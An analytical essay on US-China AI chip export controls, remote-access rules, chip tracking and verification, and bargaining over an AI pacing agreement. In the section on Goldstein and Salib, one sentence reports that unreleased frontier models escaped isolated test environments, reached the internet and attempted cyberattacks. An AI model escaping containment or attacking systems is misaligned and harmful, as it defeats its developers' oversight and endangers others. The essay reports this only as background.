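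Chung thinks the pause favours China, which can use the time to build up its system for controlling rare earths while new front companies obtain American chips. But the United States did not have to relax its limits on the chips themselves, so it conceded less than it might have.

By September 2026 China was buying soybeans as promised, but US officials said its rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to the news article *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The two governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

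Chinese retaliation therefore limits how far Washington can use its leverage, even when it wins no formal concession. It can also hurt Beijing, because it gives foreign buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. The American advantage in chips and the Chinese advantage in minerals could both be temporary, and the truce gives each side time to reduce its dependence on the other.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

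BIS released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will give Chinese companies access to "significant" compute.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because linked data centres count as one. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold covers any rental large enough for frontier training and many smaller ones.

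Under the rule, data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". To make diversion harder, BIS now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so lawsuits or revisions may follow.

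The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and said its purpose was to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions. The announcement does not mention AI safety or anything China could do to have the rule relaxed. It discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual because the bureau normally writes its own.

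Rhodium Group links this to a scandal over enforcement. Reports had emerged that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November. If the reports are accurate, the administration had left part of its leverage unused for months and got nothing from Beijing in return.

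China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). An obvious option was to let its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled later that month. In the same article, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" before the next summit. If Beijing agrees, the threat of further controls has some bargaining value for Washington, even though the offer of H200s had little.

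| Step | What Washington did | What it received | AI safety or verification term for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 and revisions | Withheld advanced chips and equipment | A larger compute lead, but no concession | None |
| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Dropped planned caps on most countries | No commitments in return | None; security standards for other countries' data centres lapsed |
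| H20 licences, July 2025 | Resumed sales | Rare-earth magnets and a promised share of revenue | None |
| Affiliates rule, November 2025 | Suspended it for a year | Suspension of China's newest rare-earth controls | None |
| H200 licences, from December 2025 | Allowed a much better chip | A share of revenue, on few sales | None; conditions on companies only |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Withheld large rentals | No concession so far | None |

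Washington has not proposed trading chips for limits on China's AI development, so none of the six steps shows whether China would accept such a deal. When Washington released chips or relaxed a rule for China, it sought minerals or money instead. Those aims would compete with any demand for AI limits in a future negotiation.

### The summits of 2026 and the AI dialogue

The two governments began to talk about AI risks in 2026, but separately from the bargaining over chips. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced mechanisms for trade and investment, a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and a promise to communicate better about AI risks.

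The governments went furthest on AI at the September meeting, where they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. Two months later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be useful but would not oblige either country to test anything.

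Bessent said the leaders agreed at Shenzhen that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024, limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "major" in the new commitment leaves room for interpretation, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting produced nothing new on chips, tariffs or rare earths.

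Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests that Washington did not make concessions on chips to get it. In its own account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, four days after BIS released the remote access rule. This is some evidence against the Cairo Review essay's claim that export controls have blocked any global safety regime. Controls and talks can coexist, at least while the talks cover subjects where both sides benefit and neither has to slow down.

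China's official position is harder on proposals to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should limit its own pace. He also urged Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

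The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, collected objections from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei openly seeks to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The ministry was answering a private essay, and its language is standard for such occasions. The quarrel did not prevent talks, since Xi agreed to the AI dialogue just ten days later. Still, Xiang raised a real difficulty, which is that China has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects the United States to use it to extend its lead. Each new control makes that expectation more reasonable.

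Washington has not been pressing for limits either. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Does denying chips speed up Chinese substitution?

If using the leverage from AI chips also destroys it, the United States has less time to use it than forecasts of Chinese production suggest. The best-known advocate of this view is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026.

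Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Their money pays for Huawei's next chip, and their engineers find the faults in Huawei's software. If these companies could buy American chips, they would keep writing programs for them, and China would stay dependent on a supply that Washington could later restrict. Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from such sales, but that does not make the reasoning wrong.

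Chhabra replied in ChinaTalk that Beijing had already decided not to rely on American technology, which looked like "a bad bet" after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. He said that under Chinese industrial policy, China typically buys a product until its own firms can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier, and finally competes with it abroad. He challenged his interviewer to name any sector in which keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked.

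Chung adds that a one-time sale puts chips in Chinese data centres permanently and helps pay for China's efforts to end its dependence on American chips. Chung prefers renting compute to Chinese customers, because the owner can cut off their access.

Dependence on Nvidia could last mainly because most AI developers write software for its platform. But Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips and Google trains on its own chips, and both switched for commercial reasons. Chhabra expects that a determined state could also switch. That may take a while, as DeepSeek showed when it tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips.

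Chhabra's history shows that the 2022 controls cannot have started China's drive for self-reliance, which weakens one version of Huang's claim. But the earlier actions against ZTE and Huawei were also American denial. If they convinced Beijing that dependence was dangerous, they support another version of the claim, that denial sped up substitution.

China was already funding its chip industry before the controls, and its national investment funds grew only somewhat faster after 2022. The first fund, set up in 2014 before any of these disputes, had about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, had about 204 billion, roughly one and a half times as much. The third, in 2024, had 344 billion, roughly one and two-thirds times the second. This is only a rough measure of China's response, because the funds cover all kinds of chips and the totals omit local subsidies and companies' own spending.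 They could therefore hide a large shift towards AI chips.

The H200 licences are the closest thing to an experiment on whether access to American chips preserves Chinese dependence on them. The H200 has sold poorly, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent this year. If access preserved dependence, Chinese companies should have bought the H200 in quantity, and Huawei's sales should have suffered. The results weaken the case that sales can restore Chinese dependence now.

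This does not settle what caused the change. Huang's supporters can argue that by 2026 no prudent buyer would rely on American supply, because Washington had already cut off even the H20 without warning. The result does not fit Chhabra's pattern well either. If Beijing were buying foreign chips until China could make its own, it would be buying H200s eagerly, because Huawei is nowhere near meeting Chinese demand. Beijing seems either to be accepting a shortage of compute now to protect Huawei's market or to be holding out for better chips, as McGuire believes it did with the H20.

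Better evidence could come from Chinese purchasing orders, which would show whether officials discouraged American chips after each new American restriction, as Huang's argument implies, or after each increase in Huawei's output, as Chhabra's implies. Comparing chips with industries where the United States never restricted sales would show how quickly Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers anyway. The most direct test would be to offer China a chip much more powerful than the H200. If Beijing refused that too, both McGuire's explanation and the case for using chip sales as a bargaining tool would look much weaker.

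### Why chipmaking equipment is a different case

Chip controls give Huawei more customers by removing Nvidia as a competitor, but equipment controls prevent Huawei's suppliers from making enough chips to serve them. Someone could therefore accept Huang's whole argument about chips and still want strict equipment controls, because China will depend on American chips only as long as it cannot produce its own. The worst combination for the United States would be to ban chip sales but allow sales of advanced chipmaking machines, which would give Huawei both a protected market and the means to supply it.

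Denying China access has a better record with chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and has withheld the necessary licence since 2019, well before the American controls of 2022. China has tried to build a substitute, but after seven years it has only a prototype.

Controls on older deep ultraviolet immersion lithography have been looser. Chung explains that China can still buy older immersion machines if it does not use them to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and that some industry experts think these machines can produce Huawei's AI chips at 7 nanometres. So China advanced in immersion lithography, where it could still buy machines, but got stuck on the extreme ultraviolet machines it could not buy. Part of the difference is technical, because extreme ultraviolet machines are far harder to build, but it is difficult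 to argue from this record that denying equipment has brought Chinese independence closer.

Equipment also offers leverage that chips lack, because a lithography machine needs spare parts and visits from specialist engineers, while a chip works for years without help from its maker. Chhabra wants controls on components and servicing to be the next step. These would affect machines already in Chinese factories, so China could not escape them just by stockpiling machines, though it could stockpile some parts.

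Much of this chipmaking equipment comes from American allies, which makes it harder to control. Senators of both parties have tried to attach a bill on the issue to the annual defence authorisation. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to seek matching controls from allied governments, and would apply American controls to foreign equipment makers if those governments refused. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf, Roll Call reports, and American industry groups warn of damage to diplomatic relations. China's government said earlier in the year that such measures would disrupt global chip supply chains.

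Equipment controls could still encourage substitution in the long run, since they give Chinese toolmakers the same protected market that chip controls give Huawei. Chinese factories' purchases are one sign of whether the controls are driving substitution. If factories choose Chinese machines even for older production lines, where better foreign machines remain legal, that would suggest the government is pursuing independence regardless of what Washington permits. Switching only after a foreign machine becomes unavailable would suggest instead that the controls are creating competitors that will eventually make the controls useless.

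## Building chip tracking while few firms make the chips

Controls on equipment keep the number of advanced chip factories small, which makes chips easier to track. If governments recorded every chip that TSMC makes from now on, they would still know where most of the world's AI compute is after other producers have caught up. Tracking also requires less from China at the start than an agreement does, because the United States and its allies can record the chips they make without Beijing's permission.

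In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say governments have to bring every new chip under monitoring, find existing undeclared chips, and make sure that monitored chips do nothing an agreement prohibits. They compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring what known chips do. That monitoring is of little use if a government can keep other chips hidden from inspectors.

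### Recording chips and their owners

Tracking would begin at the factory. TSMC or an outside inspector would record an ID for each processor, then check it again after testing, after packaging (which joins the processor to its memory) and when it is installed in a data centre. Because so few firms are involved, inspectors could also check that the amount of memory SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell for AI chips matches the number of chips TSMC packages.

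These records would show how many chips exist and who received them first. Keeping them requires no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them sufficient for tracking new chips while production stays this concentrated, because governments could halt production at the few factories if tracking failed. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. Taiwan, South Korea and the companies would also have to let inspectors see their output, which would reveal how much each customer buys.

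A registry would keep tracking chips after their first sale. Owners would report every change of ownership or location, and could sell only to other registered owners. Governments could require this as a condition of selling new chips, but existing chips would enter the registry only if their owners came forward or investigators traced the chips.

Identifying who owns AI chips is easier than finding where they are. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. The data centres it has located hold only 15 percent, although it searched just for large ones. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for several of the largest data centres,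 but it is a rough upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding.

### Checking where a chip is

An owner can declare that a chip is in Malaysia when it is in China, so a registry needs a way to test declarations. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, compared several methods and judged those that measure delay the most promising. In the procedure described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

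A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so some honest owners will fail a check and need a second one. A distant chip cannot seem closer by replying faster. The proof of identity is the weaker part of the method, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on remote checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

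The equipment would be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

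Location checks are imprecise, so they reveal little about a customer's business, which partly answers the objection that they are a form of surveillance. But they also cannot show who is using a chip. The checks would not flag a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where their owner said they were.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill would have required chipmakers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before exporting it. Under the later draft, tracking could rely on inspections of facilities, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's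 Doubts* (2026). A company's statement proves much less than a signal or an inspection, so the law's effect would depend on which of these the Commerce Department requires.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also asked for the technology to be validated at a global scale before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. It points out that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100.

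Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. That requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible.

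*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2 percent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. The software relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support, so it would not cover the older H200s that the US government has licensed for export to China. Nvidia has not announced a start date, what will happen to customers who refuse, or whether it will share the data with the US government outside of audits.

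So far, export controls have burdened businesses mostly with paperwork and delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of the new licensing rules. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. If tracked chips get licences faster, tracking could ease this burden for honest buyers.

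The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two related bills to the annual defence authorisation. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first sign of support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, but had not passed this one by 4 December.

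Scott announced his decision shortly before a hearing with Jensen Huang. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang as chief executive in late November, less than two weeks after he resigned. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the law.

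The two related bills would affect tracking differently. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, so factories outside any tracking system would take longer to produce large numbers of chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During that time the United States could not sell China these chips with tracking attached, and more of China's new compute would come from Huawei.

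### Inspecting data centres and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. They would count the chips, compare them with the registry and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspections give stronger evidence than remote checks, but they need the consent of the operator and the host government. An agreement between the United States and China would need both governments to consent.

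Inspectors cannot find undeclared sites by visiting declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need unusual cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if its owner is actively hiding it. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

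Proposed agreements would monitor sites too small for satellites to find reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty for halting progress towards superhuman AI, sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, about 600 times fewer chips than satellites can reliably find. Small sites matter because developers are getting better at training one model across several locations, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. A rule covering such small groups can work only if governments have tracked the chips from the factory.

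### Checking what a chip does

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing whether it is training a prohibited model. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check, in which the operator logs everything its chips do and the inspector reruns a sample of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

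The share of chip time left unexplained has to be very small. Suppose the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s can account for 95 percent of the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 360,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is enough time for about 5 × 10^23 operations. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, so the unexplained time from two months at one site would be enough for a prohibited run.

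**Hardware-enabled mechanisms**, features built into or added to a chip that report or limit its use, could automate some of this work. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save parts of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. The United States could make such a device a condition of export.

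In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of this device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That much time has now passed, and in 2026 the Institute for Progress found that most promising verification technologies still had no working prototype. It estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The slow progress may be due more to a lack of money and staff than to the difficulty of the problem, but governments cannot buy these devices today.

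Chinese officials fear that a device an American company puts inside a chip could give Washington hidden access, as the dispute over the H20 showed, and they cannot easily check that it does only what the seller claims. A location check doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off, but a buyer would still have to trust that the chip lacked that ability.

Equipment outside the chip is easier for both sides to inspect. IFP suggests attaching meters to a data centre's existing infrastructure to record limited information, such as power draw, and using it to infer what type of work is running. Scher and Thiergart are cautious about this method because a government determined to cheat could probably disguise its work when the measurements are this coarse, unless inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

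**Inference-only refits** would let a data centre run finished models (inference) but not train large new ones. They rely on the fact that training moves more data between groups of chips than inference does. During training, the groups repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model, while a group running a finished model only receives questions and sends back answers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

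If these 128 chips produce a million tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, the outside connection has to carry only four megabytes of output a second. One full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. Sending it over a connection of that speed would take almost six days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

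After a refit, inspectors can therefore confirm, without seeing any code, that a group of chips cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think a refit would need only minor changes to existing technology. The operator has to accept physical changes and continued monitoring but can keep serving customers, so a refit is easier to accept than a shutdown.

Better methods of distributed training reduce how much data chips need to exchange, so the permitted speed would have to fall over time. A refit also does not stop the chips from running AI systems that do AI research. If that research becomes the main danger, limiting training alone will not be enough.

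### Preparing the technology

IFP's recommendations are meant to make these tools ready for governments to use. It argues that governments can agree only to limits they can check. If they can tell whether a data centre is switched on but not what it is doing, "pacing" (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance) could turn into a complete pause. Better tools would allow a narrower agreement that restricts only the most dangerous work.

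The central recommendation is a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. It would give researchers test hardware, since one rack of current equipment can cost more than $3 million and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. It would also build a pilot data centre to show that the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost. Two American research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes.

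IFP also proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The contest would test reliability better than a demonstration by the inventor, because both sides of a real agreement would have a strong incentive to defeat the equipment.

In case governments need an agreement before the technology is ready, IFP wants American intelligence agencies to learn where foreign compute is and how its owners use it. They could do this without China's consent, but they might have to keep their methods secret, which would make it hard to prove a violation to others.

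### How quickly a registry would cover the world's chips

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor g each year and every new chip enters a registry. The unregistered stock then cannot grow, and after n years it makes up at most 1/g^n of the total. If g is 3, the unregistered share is at most a third after one year and a ninth after two. But each year of delay in starting the registry triples the stock that investigators have to trace.

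If g is about 2.5, Epoch AI's growth rate for sales, the unregistered share would be 40 percent after one year and 16 percent after two. The share would fall faster if existing owners cooperated. If investigators registered all the chips whose owners Epoch AI has already traced, it would be about 9 percent after one year and 4 percent after two, assuming those chips are typical in power.

If factories outside the scheme supply a fraction c of new compute each year, the unregistered share after n years is c + (1 − c)/g^n, which never falls below c. The table uses g = 2.5. A c of 4 percent is close to Huawei's present output relative to Nvidia's, and 15 percent represents a large expansion of Chinese production.

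| Years since registration began | All new chips registered | 4 percent of new compute outside | 15 percent of new compute outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 3% | 6% | 17% |

In the first two years, most of the unregistered compute is old stock, and Chinese production makes little difference unless it expands greatly. By the fourth year, Chinese production accounts for more than half of the unregistered compute, even in the 4 percent case. An early start can therefore register most compute without China's cooperation, but registering the last few percent requires inspectors to have access to Chinese factories.

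The later a registry starts, the more compute it would miss. A complete registry that started at the beginning of 2027 would leave 3 percent of the world's compute unregistered at the end of 2030. Starting a year later would leave 6 percent, and two years later 16 percent. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the world's stock of compute has roughly quadrupled since lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The number of chips has grown more slowly because each new generation is more powerful, so the work of tracing them has not quadrupled.

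The falling share of unregistered chips can also be falsely reassuring. After two years they make up only 16 percent of the total, but they can still do as much computing as all the world's chips could when the registry opened. These older chips become less useful for keeping up with the leaders, but better algorithms make them more useful to a country that wants only to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability.

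The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not create a registry of this kind. The United States has received 72 percent of new compute since 2022. If that continued and nobody registered those chips, the unregistered share of the world's compute would never fall below 72 percent. This gap doesn't matter for catching smugglers, but it means China could not use the system to check American compliance with an agreement.

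Although unregistered chips would provide only four percent of the world's new compute, nearly all of that compute would be in China, one of the two countries that an agreement most needs to cover. Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone would fill 88 data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. The United States can register TSMC's chips with its allies' consent, but inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei.

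## Offering and withholding chips to obtain an agreement

The United States would need China's consent to inspect Chinese factories and data centres, or to limit what Chinese developers train. It could seek that consent by threatening to withhold chips, offering to supply them, or both.

A threat that works requires the United States to give up little, because it never has to carry the threat out. An offer that works gives China more computing power, so each one reduces the American advantage. The United States can threaten to cut off only what China still receives, and it can offer only what it now withholds, so a new export control removes a possible threat and creates a possible offer. Until November 2026, for example, the United States could have threatened to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American chips abroad. It has since restricted those rentals without asking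 for anything in return, so it can now only offer to restore them.

### Trade throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the most direct proposal for using a threat to get an agreement that slows AI development. They argue that China will not sign a pacing agreement, which would slow both countries, if it puts China permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten throttling, which means deliberately holding back China's AI development, and give it up in exchange for pacing.

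Goldstein and Salib published the proposal in October 2026, a few weeks after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Unreleased models inside frontier companies had recently escaped their isolated test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. But Goldstein and Salib had already favoured cooperation in 2025. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) treated a Chinese company's success as a reason to collaborate. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) urged both governments to back a single laboratory. The 2026 proposal still aims for cooperation but adds a threat.

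The article on a joint laboratory also suggests why China would refuse second place. Goldstein and Salib wrote that the countries in the race believe whoever wins will "rule the world". A government that believes this cannot regard second place as a smaller prize, because the winner would rule its country too. China also has a reason to wait, because the compute ratio falls from about 7 to 3 by 2030 in Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario for China. An agreement that fixed today's ratio would prevent that fall.

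Washington could use its control over hardware to limit China's computing power in several ways. It could end the remaining rentals, which would take effect as soon as data centres closed the accounts. It could refuse all chip licences and pursue smugglers harder, though most of the effect would take a year or two. It could also withhold spare parts and servicing for chipmaking machines, which would hurt Chinese factories more slowly but be harder to evade. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement would double the compute ratio in 2027. Washington can apply all these measures by degrees, which suits an agreement about pace better than an all-or-nothing ban would.

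In return, China would get relief from the restrictions and slower American progress at the frontier. The slower progress may be worth more, because permission to buy chips does little for a Chinese developer if American companies use many more of them to pull further ahead. China's gain would also depend on the terms, which could keep the gap at its current size or let China catch up to an agreed level under inspection. Only a deal that let China catch up would meet Goldstein and Salib's condition.

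### What each side would accept

Political scientists use a bargaining model to explain why countries sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between humans and AI systems, and it fits a race between two countries equally well.

Suppose that everything at stake in the race adds up to 1, and that the United States can expect a share *p* of it if the two countries race. Racing also causes losses of *a* for the United States and *b* for China on the same scale, including money spent, accidents and the risk of war. The United States therefore expects *p* − *a* from racing, and China expects 1 − *p* − *b*.

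If an agreement would give the United States a share s and China the rest, the United States prefers it to racing when s is greater than p − a. China prefers it when 1 − s is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently, when s is less than p + b. Both countries are therefore better off with any American share in the bargaining range between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, so a deal is possible only because racing causes losses.

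If p is 0.6 and both costs are 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the United States then gains a larger lead in compute, which makes it more likely to win and lets it take more precautions. If p rises to 0.8 and a falls to 0.05, the range runs from 0.75 to 1.

| | Smaller American lead | Larger American lead |
|---|---|---|
| American share from racing (p) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cost of racing to the United States (a) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
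| Cost of racing to China (b) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What the United States expects from racing, after costs | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| What China expects from racing, after costs | 0.2 | 0 |
| American shares that both sides prefer to racing | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 1 |
| American gain from a deal that splits the stakes 75–25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Chinese gain from the same deal | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With the smaller lead, Washington is eager for a 75–25 deal, but Beijing is almost indifferent to it. The larger lead makes Beijing want the deal badly, but Washington no longer gains anything from it.

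*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes this problem in terms of each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Improving America's alternative worsens China's, at least if one side's gain in the race is the other's loss, and this gives China a stronger incentive to settle. But it also makes racing more attractive to Washington. Marsh thinks extra leverage could help if the United States strongly preferred a deal and China was stalling. If both already wanted a deal about equally, making the race safer for the United States could shrink the bargaining range and make agreement less likely. In the post's example, the range shrinks from 0.4 to 0.25. Marsh is unsure whether export controls help on balance, and says opinions within the AI Futures Project vary.

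*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) notes that neither government currently favours slowing AI development. More leverage would strengthen Washington's position in a negotiation, but Washington has not yet decided to seek one.

### Which threats leave room for a deal

A larger lead may reduce the danger of racing less than Washington thinks. An accident with a Chinese model could also harm Americans, so *a* has to include part of the danger that Chinese developers create. In one version of Gan's economic model, in which the follower keeps racing, two precautions lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raise the world's. If Washington took this into account and set *a* at 0.2 instead of 0.05, the range with the larger lead would be 0.6 to 1, as wide as before. Persuading American officials that racing is dangerous could therefore help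 secure a deal as much as putting pressure on Beijing would.

The model also assumes that the two sides can divide what is at stake. Under Gan's agreements, each country keeps the share of strategic control it would have had anyway, and both gain by avoiding some risk and expense. In the model, this corresponds to an American share of exactly p, which always lies within the range. So China should accept a deal that freezes its inferior position if the deal lets it avoid a costly race.

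But if Goldstein and Salib are right, permanent second place may be worth almost nothing to China, which would then sign only if the American share were no more than half. With the smaller American lead, both countries would accept an American share between 0.4 and 0.5. With the larger lead, no share would be acceptable to both, because Washington would insist on at least 0.75. To produce an agreement, the threat would have to alarm Beijing without making Washington so confident that it stopped offering equal terms.

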